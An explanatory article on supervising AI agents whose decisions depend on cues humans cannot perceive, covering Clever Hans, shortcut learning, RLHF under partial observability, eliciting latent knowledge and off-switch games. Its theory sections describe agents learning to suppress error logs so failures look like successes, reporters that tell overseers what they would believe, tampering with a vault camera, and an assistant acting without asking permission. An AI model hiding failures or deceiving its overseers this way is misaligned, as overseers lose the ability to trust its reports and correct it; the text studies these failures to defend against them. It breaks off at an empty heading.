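# Overseeing agents whose decisions rely on cues their human supervisors cannot perceive

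## What supervisors cannot perceive, and why it matters

A supervisor is the person who judges, corrects or approves what an AI system does, during training or in everyday use. Supervisors cannot perceive much of the information these systems act on. Self-driving cars may steer partly by laser range measurements, and medical classifiers can respond to differences in pixel brightness too slight for the eye to see. An imperceptible cue is information that affects an agent's decision but that the supervisor cannot sense or distinguish unaided. A supervisor may therefore watch a system make many good decisions without knowing whether the cue behind them will be reliable at another hospital or on another road.

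In *GIFT*, Sarusi (2026) trained two policies for a robot hand on the same human demonstrations. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what an agent senses into what it does. One policy received estimates of fingertip force among its inputs, while Sarusi set those inputs to zero for the other. Each policy held a plastic cup intact in all 25 attempts, and the two look the same on video. But the median grip force was 1.20 newtons for the policy with force inputs and 2.55 newtons for the one without. The difference does not matter with an empty cup, but a supervisor who approved the firmer grip based on the video might later find that it damages softer objects, such as a ripe peach.

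The two policies differ in their observation space, the full set of inputs a policy receives. The supervisor effectively has one too, and it may not overlap much with the agent's.

### Three kinds of imperceptible cue

Some cues come from sensors that the supervisor lacks. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, a gyroscope measures rotation, and an infrared camera detects light at wavelengths the eye cannot see. This mismatch will probably last because designers do not aim to copy human senses exactly. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) ask that a humanoid robot's sensing be comparable to a person's in overall coverage, but accept that it will be better than human senses in some respects and worse in others.

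People can sense force and torque (twisting force at a joint), but only in their own bodies. Engineers call a robot's sensing of its own joint positions, speeds and forces proprioception, and people have the same faculty. Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out that in people, touch corrects a slipping grip within a tenth of a second, before vision registers the slip. Someone watching even a human hand would therefore notice the slip too late. A supervisor who saw every command a robot received could still not know how hard its hand pressed, because nearly all learned robot policies issue target positions, typically 5 to 50 times a second. Separate servo loops running at up to 1,000 cycles a second then convert the gap between target and actual position into torque.

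Other cues are patterns that supervisors cannot detect even when they have time to study the record containing them. For example, ophthalmologists cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina at better than chance, according to the psychophysical evidence that *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites. Neural networks can, and *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one that Korot and colleagues trained on 175,825 photographs and that achieved an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

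At least part of this retinal cue is anatomical. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which a simple regression on measured quantities, such as the angle of the vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the color around it, reached an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. Women's discs, for example, were more oval. Instruments can therefore measure some of what people fail to pick out. There is no agreed explanation for the gap between 0.78 and 0.93, if figures from different populations can be compared at all. Image networks also use high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people, according to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). These include nonrobust features, which are predictive patterns that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse.

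Supervisors can also miss cues that are in plain view. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* recounts an experiment in which researchers at Harvard's Visual Attention Lab asked 24 experienced radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of the lungs. Into the last scan they faded a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers similar studies in which the unexpected object mattered clinically, such as a large breast mass, and notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find the next. People searching for disease are poorly placed to notice when a model has learned from something else in the image. One pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues discuss had learned to recognize the hospital,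 for example from a metal token visible on the scan.

These problems need different remedies. An on-screen force gauge shows supervisors forces they cannot feel, and measurement software may reveal a pattern too faint for them to make out. Neither tool helps a radiologist who looked at the gorilla without noticing it, because that person needs someone to point it out.

### Clever Hans

The classic case of an imperceptible cue is Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolmaster. Hans tapped out answers to questions about arithmetic, spelling and the calendar. Thirteen people examined him in September 1904, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. Some watched von Osten's head or eyes and others his hands, but they found no movement that could serve as a signal.

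*Clever Hans*, a book by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published in German in 1907, describes how investigators tested the horse by varying the conditions instead of relying on observation. In one series, Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals. Hans got 98% of 42 answers right when the questioner knew the number, but 8% of 49 when nobody present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could know the total. He got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer. These trials established that Hans could neither read numerals nor add, without anyone needing to know what he was using instead.

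Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% (two of 35) when he certainly could not. The visual cue turned out to be a slight upward jerk of the head, which questioners made without knowing it as the taps reached the number they expected. Pfungst estimated from laboratory recordings of other people that von Osten's jerk was no more than a fifth of a millimeter. As a final check, Pfungst gave the signal on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results.

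Blinding is easy to spoil, which matters for anyone designing such a test today. An earlier, smaller set of blinders left Pfungst unsure in 39 of 108 trials whether Hans had peeked, and the horse did well in those trials. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight would have found Hans right about half the time and concluded that vision was unnecessary. In a calendar test, Hans got four dates right although the questioner did not know them, but the groom, who was standing by, turned out to know them. It also matters that the line between a pattern people cannot discriminate and a cue they merely overlook shifts with training. Pfungst learned to see the head jerk after some practice, while spectators who did not know what to look for never caught it, however closely they watched.

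### Sound signals and shortcuts

Hans gave correct answers for a reason that failed as soon as the questioner was ignorant. For the equivalent in machine learning, Geirhos and colleagues supply the definition that most later work builds on. Start with every rule a network could implement. Some of them solve the training examples, and some of those also solve fresh examples from the same source, which is the ordinary way to test a model. A shortcut is a rule that gets this far and then fails under distribution shift, that is, when the data differ systematically from the training data. The intended solution keeps working. (The word shortcut also serves for the cue that such a rule depends on.)

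In one toy example, a small network was trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, as the moons were smaller. Shape, pixel count and location all predicted the label perfectly in the training data, so the network could not have determined from those data which one its designers intended it to use.

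Training tends to settle on whatever is easiest to learn. It may also favor the shortcut when the proper cue is noisier than the accidental one, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that defines these terms formally. A correlation between an input feature and the target is spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A model takes a shortcut when its decisions rest on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, where ducks are found on water more often than sparrows are. Others come from how someone gathered the data, as when one photographer signed all the pictures of waterbirds. Relevance depends on the task, so if the aim is to classify birds by where they live, the water in the background becomes the proper evidence and the bill and feet become a distraction.

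The two definitions mostly pick out the same cues when people can see them, but differ when people cannot. One can test whether a cue survives a distribution shift without understanding it. But a person has to decide whether the cue is relevant, and nobody can do that for a pattern they are unable to name. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) considers the possibility that a network might succeed on a large and poorly understood data set because it has found features that generalize well and for which no human yet has a concept. Boge contrasts this "Actually Smart Hans" with the usual Clever Hans. The two look alike to a supervisor, since both give right answers for reasons the supervisor cannot follow. A rule against all unfamiliar cues would therefore exclude good ones too, including the force readings that let Sarusi's robot hold a cup gently.

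A high score does not show which cues a model relies on. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added a cough to every utterance labeled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. The AUC for recognizing happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so anyone who saw only those two figures would have preferred the model that relied on coughs.

### What a supervisor can examine

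A supervisor who suspects that an agent is using an imperceptible cue has four sources of evidence: the agent's behavior, the outcomes, the agent's responses to altered inputs, and the internals of its policy.

Most supervisors usually have only an agent's behavior to go on, and behavior is weak evidence of which cues the agent uses. People tend to assume that an agent that performs as they would also uses the information they would use. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story, based on a colleague's recollection of the early 1990s, about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle shades of color, despite their poor color vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. Hans misled people in the same way. When the questioner's head jerk came a little late, the horse stopped its hoof in mid-air, which looked like a pupil catching a mistake at the last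 moment.

Supervisors can learn more from outcomes, such as whether the diagnosis was right or the cup arrived whole, provided the outcomes come from varied enough conditions. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) warns that Clever Hans effects typically pass ordinary validation and appear as errors only after deployment. *Model Science* (2025) mentions validating a model on data from a different region as one precaution. The accuracy of Korot and colleagues' retinal network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on outside data. A fall of that size suggests that some of what the network had learned was peculiar to the original dataset, though a change in the mix of patients could also cause one, and the figure doesn't show what the peculiar part might be.

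Pfungst's method of altering the inputs can be applied directly to machine learning systems. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied it to five collections of speech recordings, four of which researchers use to develop automatic diagnosis. They cut out the speech and trained classifiers on the gaps. In TORGO, a collection for dysarthria (slurred or weak speech from poor muscle control), classifiers scored higher on the silent parts than on the full recordings with all three sets of acoustic features tried. With one set, the scores were 0.90 for the silent parts and 0.82 for the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. The problem is not universal, since the full recordings did clearly better every time in a smartphone collection for Parkinson's disease. The TORGO result also needs some caution, because the collection has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing,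 and because dysarthria affects breathing, so the pauses may contain some signs of the disorder itself. However, running noise-removal software over the silent parts lowered their score with every feature set, as one would expect if the classifier had been relying on background noise. The method's main limitation is that somebody has to guess what to alter, which is harder for a network with thousands of inputs than it was for Pfungst, who had only a few senses to test.

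Supervisors can also inspect a model's internals. The most common tool is the saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the model's output. Audits with explanation tools of this general kind have repeatedly found hidden failures in models with high accuracy, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). When Jouaiti and Ma ranked the features behind their TORGO classifier, loudness ranked first, and loudness can depend on little more than microphone placement. They evened out the volume and retrained the classifier, which now relied on variation in the resonances of the voice, a feature related to speech. Outcome figures would not have revealed the change, since the score was 0.83, practically the same as before. But a map may not help a supervisor much when people cannot discriminate the pattern the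 model uses. For the retinal network, the important region was the fovea, the center of sharp vision, and ophthalmologists cannot tell men from women by looking at it, even though they examine foveas routinely.

Supervisors' judgments also shape policies during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs or actions, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training pushes the policy toward those predicted preferences. People comparing clips of Sarusi's two policies would have no grounds for preferring the gentle grip to the hard one unless they also saw the force readings. Theorists call it partial observability when the supervisor sees only part of the state of the world.

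## Mathematical results on feedback from supervisors who see less than the agent

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one of the first demonstrations of RLHF, in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by comparing video clips. The hand instead learned to hover in front of the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. The video lacked depth, so the researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distances.

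The case does not show whether this was bad luck or is to be expected whenever a supervisor sees less than the agent. Several groups have since studied this mathematically. Their results are also relevant to two obvious remedies, collecting more feedback and interpreting it more cleverly.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an agent that moves through a sequence of states, called a trajectory. Each trajectory has a true return G, the sum of the rewards for its states. The agent sees the states, but the supervisor sees only an observation of each, such as a video frame or a line in a log, and has to guess the rest. A matrix B records these guesses, with a row for every sequence of observations and a column for every trajectory. Each entry is the probability that the supervisor gives to that trajectory after those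 observations. Multiplying B by G therefore gives the return the supervisor expects after each sequence of observations.

When comparing two clips, the supervisor in this model usually picks the one with the higher expected return, and does so more reliably the larger the difference. Standard RLHF takes no account of B. It treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened, and so it infers the following return for a trajectory s:

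G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Here O(s) is what the supervisor saw, and the sum runs over every possible trajectory s′. A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the trajectories it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over the same trajectories. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects a policy with the highest apparent value. The proof assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the supervisor, though different states may look alike.

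An invented example shows how far the two values can differ. Suppose a robot hand lifts cups. A gentle lift is worth 10, a lift that crushes the cup is worth 2, and a dropped cup is worth 0. The supervisor watches video from an angle at which the two kinds of lift look identical and believes that 80% of lifts are gentle, so every lift looks worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. One policy always grips gently. The other grips more firmly, so it crushes every cup it lifts but drops fewer.

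| | Gentle policy | Crushing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful lifts | 70% | 95% |
| True value of a lift | 10 | 2 |
| Apparent value of a lift | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| True value of the policy (J) | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| Apparent value of the policy (J_obs) | 5.88 | 7.98 |

RLHF would select the crushing policy however suspicious the supervisor was. All lifts look the same to the supervisor, so suspicion lowers the apparent value of both policies by the same proportion, and the policy that drops fewer cups still gets the higher rating. Even a supervisor convinced that every lift crushed the cup would rate the gentle policy at 1.4 and the crushing policy at 1.9. The gentle policy is actually better if it succeeds more than 19% of the time, but RLHF would prefer it only if it succeeded more than 95% of the time.

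### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues classify the supervisor's errors by direction. The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, again with a minimum of zero. They average both over the trajectories a policy produces, and then define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy:

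- A policy exhibits deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is larger than the reference policy's and its apparent value is higher.
- A policy exhibits overjustification if its average underestimation error is smaller than the reference policy's but its true value is lower.

Overjustification is meant to describe an agent that gives up something of value to make its good work visible. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

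Theorem 4.5 uses the truly best policy as the reference. If observations are deterministic, RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the selected policy must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because the selected policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its J_obs − J must be larger. J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, so it can increase only if overestimation grows or underestimation shrinks. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound on the change in evaluation error, which must be at least as large as the true value lost. In the cups example, the change is 7.2 and the loss is 5.1.

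The supervisor in that example overestimates the crushing policy by 6.08 and underestimates the gentle one by 1.12, so the crushing policy meets both definitions. The term "overjustification" fits this policy poorly, since the hand reveals nothing to anyone. Underestimation falls to zero because there are no gentle lifts left to undervalue. The definitions concern the size of errors and do not require the agent to intend to deceive. Overestimating a policy also does not prove that the policy is bad, as Lang and colleagues construct cases in which supervisors overrate the best policy or underrate an inferior one.

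The main examples involve an agent that installs software while the supervisor reads a log. In one, the agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but the supervisor would consider a hidden failure worse by a further amount r. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the supervisor has to guess whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. When CUDA is worth attempting, RLHF trains the agent to suppress errors if the supervisor, seeing such a log, puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r). Suppose the installation has a 50% chance of success, r = 1, and the supervisor finds the two explanations equally likely. The supervisor would then value suppressing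 errors at 4.5, although it is worth 3.0, and would correctly value installing with normal logging at 3.5.

Suspicion helps here, unlike in the cups example, because a hidden failure and a success look different in the log. But too much suspicion can lead the supervisor to penalize a correct decision. If the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop after the drivers. A supervisor who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will rate this decision at −4.4. RLHF then trains the agent to attempt the installation with full logging, which has a true value of −2.5.

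The other example concerns NumPy, a Python library that by default logs nothing when it installs successfully. A trusting supervisor assumes NumPy was installed even though the log doesn't show it, so the agent learns to skip the installation. If the supervisor is distrustful, the agent learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. When Lang and colleagues simulated the two examples over a range of settings, the learned policy matched the theory in every CUDA case and all but four NumPy cases. They also extend the theorem to direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model.

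### Why more comparisons may not help

These failures arise partly because RLHF does not account for the supervisor's limits. Suppose the learning algorithm were given exactly what the supervisor saw and believed. In the cup example, it could treat the rating of 8.4 as 80% of the value of a gentle lift plus 20% of the value of a crushing one. But many pairs of values give the same total. A supervisor who valued gentle lifts at 8 and crushing lifts at 10 would also rate every lift at 8.4, and would answer every comparison in the same way. For that supervisor, the crushing policy would be the right choice, with a value of 9.5 against 5.6 for the gentle policy.

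Therefore, no number of further video comparisons can distinguish the values (10, 2) from (8, 10). Displaying a force reading beside the video would make this possible, because the supervisor could then compare a lift known to be gentle with one known to be crushing. The supervisor would prefer the gentle lift if the values were (10, 2) and the crushing lift if they were (8, 10).

Theorem 5.2 states that, in general, feedback determines the return function only up to two kinds of change, even with unlimited comparisons and a correct model of the supervisor. The first is adding a constant, which does not affect which policy is best. The second is what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that adds up rewards into returns. It contains every change to the returns that could come from changing the rewards of individual states and that averages to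 zero under the supervisor's beliefs, whatever the observations. Moving from (10, 2) to (8, 10) is such a change, since −2 with a weight of 80% cancels +8 with a weight of 20%.

In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, so a learner with a correct model of the supervisor can recover the right returns. The CUDA example is ambiguous because a successful installation looks the same to the supervisor whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Feedback therefore determines only an average of the two values. Even with a perfect model of the supervisor, a learner could assign an arbitrarily high value to success with suppressed errors and so learn to hide failures.

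Lang and colleagues tested this remedy on four simulated cases, all of which standard RLHF got wrong. An algorithm that accounted for the supervisor's beliefs found the best policy in three. Ambiguity remained in both CUDA cases. The algorithm failed in one, and the researchers attribute its success in the other to luck, so their theory explains only the two NumPy successes. Conditions were also ideal, because the supervisor was synthetic and the algorithm had the supervisor's exact beliefs and choice probabilities.

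Comparisons can also be uninformative even when supervisors can see everything relevant. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes feedback from people who pay only partial attention to what they are judging. An even split between two options may mean that they are about equally good, or that nobody looked closely. According to the paper, the resulting limits come from the labels themselves, so no better method of analysis can overcome them.

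### Modeling what supervisors believe

Any method that corrects for the supervisor's beliefs has to specify them. In a realistic task, it is impractical to write down a probability for every possible trajectory, and people do not think in such terms. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace trajectories with features, such as whether the cup is intact. Each trajectory has certain features, each observation leads the supervisor to believe that certain features are present, and the supervisor assigns a value to each feature. They apply this to the 2017 robot hand. If the algorithm took into account that a supervisor had approved a clip because the hand seemed to be holding the ball, it could credit the approval to holding the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

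A belief model is called complete if the supervisor's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. This holds whenever the features of every trajectory are a weighted sum of the beliefs that different observations produce. Video alone does not meet this condition in the cup example, because every lift produces the same belief, 80% gentle and 20% crushing, and no multiple of that belief equals a purely gentle lift.

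A little extra information would fix this. Suppose the supervisor also rates a few lifts that a force reading identifies as gentle, and gives them 10. The algorithm can then calculate the value of a crushing lift as (8.4 − 0.8 × 10) / 0.2 = 2, although the supervisor has never knowingly seen one. If the algorithm wrongly assumed that the supervisor believed 75% of lifts were gentle, it would get 3.6, and with 60% it would get 6. It would still correctly choose the gentle policy for any assumed figure above about 39%. Lang and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 5.4) that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, although the guarantee weakens if the supervisor's beliefs barely distinguish one outcome from another.

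Lang and Forré do not expect developers to specify anyone's features exactly. They prove that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and can represent all the values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained network, hoping that a linear translation can turn those representations into human concepts. The work is theoretical, and experiments are needed to determine whether such a translation exists for a given supervisor.

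Li and colleagues object that belief models don't suit open-ended tasks because someone must specify the possible beliefs by hand. They instead add a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the full record of what the agent did and earns reward for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation, and the agent loses reward for each one the verifier confirms. In the cups example, a penalty of more than 2.21 per crushing lift would make the gentle policy the better choice. The main theorem guarantees an honest agent at equilibrium if the penalties are large enough and the verifier's expected score, even in the worst case, differs from a perfect verifier's by less than half the score for a correct accusation.

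In experiments with small language models, the method beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception in a role-playing task. This is encouraging for agents that work through text and tool calls, because a monitor can quote the evidence. The method is harder to apply to a record of joint torques, since a verifier could confirm that a lift was too firm only if someone had already determined how much force the object could take.

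### Asking the agent what it knows

A supervisor who could ask the robot whether the cup was intact, and trust the answer, would not need to see the force readings. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a system to give such answers. In its thought experiment, an AI operates a vault that protects a diamond, while people watch through a camera. A part of the AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out plans whose forecasts people like. Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not forecast the resulting video.

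The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. Developers would train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers and hope that it stayed accurate on harder ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when people would be wrong, which is when a supervisor most needs help. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it reproduces them. Like RLHF with G_obs, it replaces what happened with what a person would think had happened.

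Christiano and colleagues consider adding more cameras and sensors. They favor having many independent ones but are unwilling to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that fool every sensor. Better depth cues did solve the problem for the robot hand in 2017, but the objection is stronger for systems that can search widely for whatever a new sensor misses.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument. In one example, a drone streams its camera and lidar data to a supervisor who cannot interpret the lidar points. The drone's AI may therefore know the size and distance of nearby objects much better than the supervisor does, even though the supervisor has all the drone's measurements. Giving supervisors everything the agent observes may therefore not be enough.

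Two mathematical results concern training a system to answer questions. If the evaluator's feedback contains mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, then every agent that performs optimally under all conditions will be dishonest, because it reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce such an agent. This second result applies to any training method that does not favor some equally capable agents over others. It does not establish how likely the bad outcome is, and it does not rule out avoiding it with methods that examine more than behavior, such as the agent's internals. The proofs also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which is doubtful for a network that relies on patterns for which nobody has a concept.

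Researchers are still looking for training methods that favor the direct translator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality and telling it the quality each time, so that developers can later ask for the behavior suited to an ideal evaluator. This requires the model to extrapolate beyond any evaluator used in training. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) considers methods that train on easy questions or use no human labels. These methods have performed well on a variety of datasets, but it is unclear whether they will work on tasks beyond human ability.

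### Agents that share the supervisor's goals

In the RLHF results, the agent ends up pursuing the wrong objective, but differences in information cause difficulties even when the objective is right. Theorists study the second problem with assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which the assistant has reason to keep the person informed. The assistant attempts a CUDA installation, which succeeds half the time, on a machine with logging turned off. The person then decides whether to run an experiment that yields +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, the person should not run the experiment, so the best assistant turns logging on, which raises the average payoff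 from 0 to 0.5. In a very similar setting, RLHF gave an agent reason to hide errors.

An assistant with private information may do best by hiding information from the person it helps. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can tell which ones are compatible with the other software. If it cannot send a message, its best policy is to remove the incompatible versions from the list, so that the person chooses well without knowing why. Emmons and colleagues prove that hiding is unnecessary if the assistant can freely tell the person everything it observes, in terms the person understands. They doubt that these conditions usually hold, and the conditions clearly fail when a cue is imperceptible to people and has no name in human language.

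More information can also lead people to make worse choices. In another example, a person chooses between two command options, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 more than the other. A manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary only identifies the better option. Under the paper's standard model of human error, people get an average payoff of 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, because those who learn that little is at stake choose less carefully.

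A person who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate beliefs about the world even when the assistant hides observations. Lang and colleagues find the same for RLHF, where apparent and true value coincide if the supervisor knows the policy and reasons perfectly. For example, someone who knew which policy had produced each clip of a cup being lifted would value the lifts correctly. But the researchers consider this assumption unrealistic. It is especially unrealistic when the agent relies on imperceptible cues, because the supervisor would have to know how the policy responds to inputs they cannot sense.

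In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant should let a person stop it. Earlier work showed that an assistant unsure of a rational person's preferences will always defer, provided the person knows everything the assistant knows. In the paper's main example, an assistant has some code for deleting files and can see whether the code suits old or new operating systems. Only the person knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations of code and operating system are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

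| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and refuse on version 1.0 to avoid a crash, which has a payoff of -5. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without permission, even though it has the same payoffs as the person.

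An assistant can always defer to a person whose information includes everything relevant in its own. Short of that, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant of the example, telling the person the full version number instead of just its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but also leads the assistant to ask less often. Garber and colleagues show that letting the assistant send a limited message can have the same effect. A supervisor should therefore not judge an extra display only by whether the agent asks for permission more often. These conclusions assume that the agent and supervisor share goals. When supervisors cannot be sure of an agent's goals, they may reasonably accept a lower expected payoff in exchange for the chance to stop it.

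### What the models leave out

The supervisor's beliefs are rarely known, because developers usually record which clip someone preferred but not what that person thought was happening in it. Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs can differ from person to person, and that people in complex environments form beliefs about a few relevant features at most. In the cup example, the supervisor might never think about the force of the grip. Theorem 4.5 still applies to such a person because it allows any beliefs, but a remedy that requires knowing those beliefs can't be applied.

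The theorem also concerns the best policies that unlimited data and perfect optimization could find. Real training has neither, and may stop well before a policy learns that crushing cups is rewarded. The examples contain only a handful of states, which the researchers chose to isolate the problem, so they do not show how often a supervisor's blind spots matter in practice.

A less obvious gap is that Theorem 4.5 addresses hidden consequences but not hidden cues. The crushing policy does damage during training that the supervisor fails to see. A classifier that recognizes the hospital instead of the disease may do no damage during training, because its answers there are correct. Its true and apparent values are then equal, so Theorem 4.5 does not cover this case. The closest result is a lemma by Friedl and colleagues about training conditions in which two different objectives reward the same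 behavior. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may then produce one that pursues the wrong objective once conditions change. Finding out which cue a particular network has learned requires testing it.

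## Experiments on image networks

Image networks are well suited to such tests because experimenters can alter any pixel and retrain the network as often as they like. Most of the experiments concern nonrobust features. A tiny change chosen to reverse such a feature is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers usually limit it to a few brightness levels per pixel, on the 0 to 255 scale of digital images.

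*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value multiplied by the label is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful is nonrobust.

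A pattern too faint to see can still predict a diagnosis. Suppose that each of the 1,024 pixels in a small scan is on average 1 level above some reference brightness in sick patients and 1 level below it in healthy ones, with random variation of about 16 levels. A guess based on one pixel is right 52% of the time. The sum over all the pixels averages +1,024 or −1,024, and if the pixels vary independently, its random variation is only 16 × √1,024 = 512, so the sign of the sum is right for about 98% of scans. If someone darkens every pixel of the sick patients' scans by 2 levels, which a person would probably not notice, the average sum for those scans becomes −1,024 and the same rule gets about 98% of them wrong.

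*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) similarly models real nonrobust features as weaker and more numerous than robust ones. In its synthetic data, robust features have 30 times the amplitude of nonrobust ones.

### The relabeling experiment

Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment to find out whether ordinary photographs contain such patterns:

1. Train a network on correctly labeled images.
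2. For each training image, choose a class at random and search for a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the perturbed image with the chosen class.
4. Train a new network on the relabeled images only.
5. Test the new network on untouched images with their correct labels.

To a person, the images in step 4 look like the originals with random labels, such as a dog labeled "ship". The visible shapes and colors are almost useless for predicting the label, so the new network has to learn from the perturbations. It can do better than chance in step 5 only if the patterns in the perturbations also occur in natural images and predict their classes there.

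On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the new network got 63.3% of the test images right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. On a restricted version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%.

One objection is that a perturbation might add a trace of something visible, such as a faint outline of a ship. Follow-up work found that such leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by replacing the random choice with a fixed rule, for example that every dog becomes a horse. A network that learned from visible shapes would then label every dog in the test set a horse. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, but this was still far too high for a network that relied on what people see. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026)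 reproduced both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random version on five public collections: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). They changed each pixel by at most 4 levels. A specialist would have seen ordinary images with the wrong labels in the new training sets.

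The networks trained on them did well above chance on untouched scans in all five collections. Mouton and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy across classes so that common diagnoses do not dominate. It was 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, where it gives 50%. Leakage may explain a little of this, since there was no fixed-rule version. The pneumonia result is still striking, because a network trained to rely mainly on robust features scored only 83.68%.

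### Adversarial training

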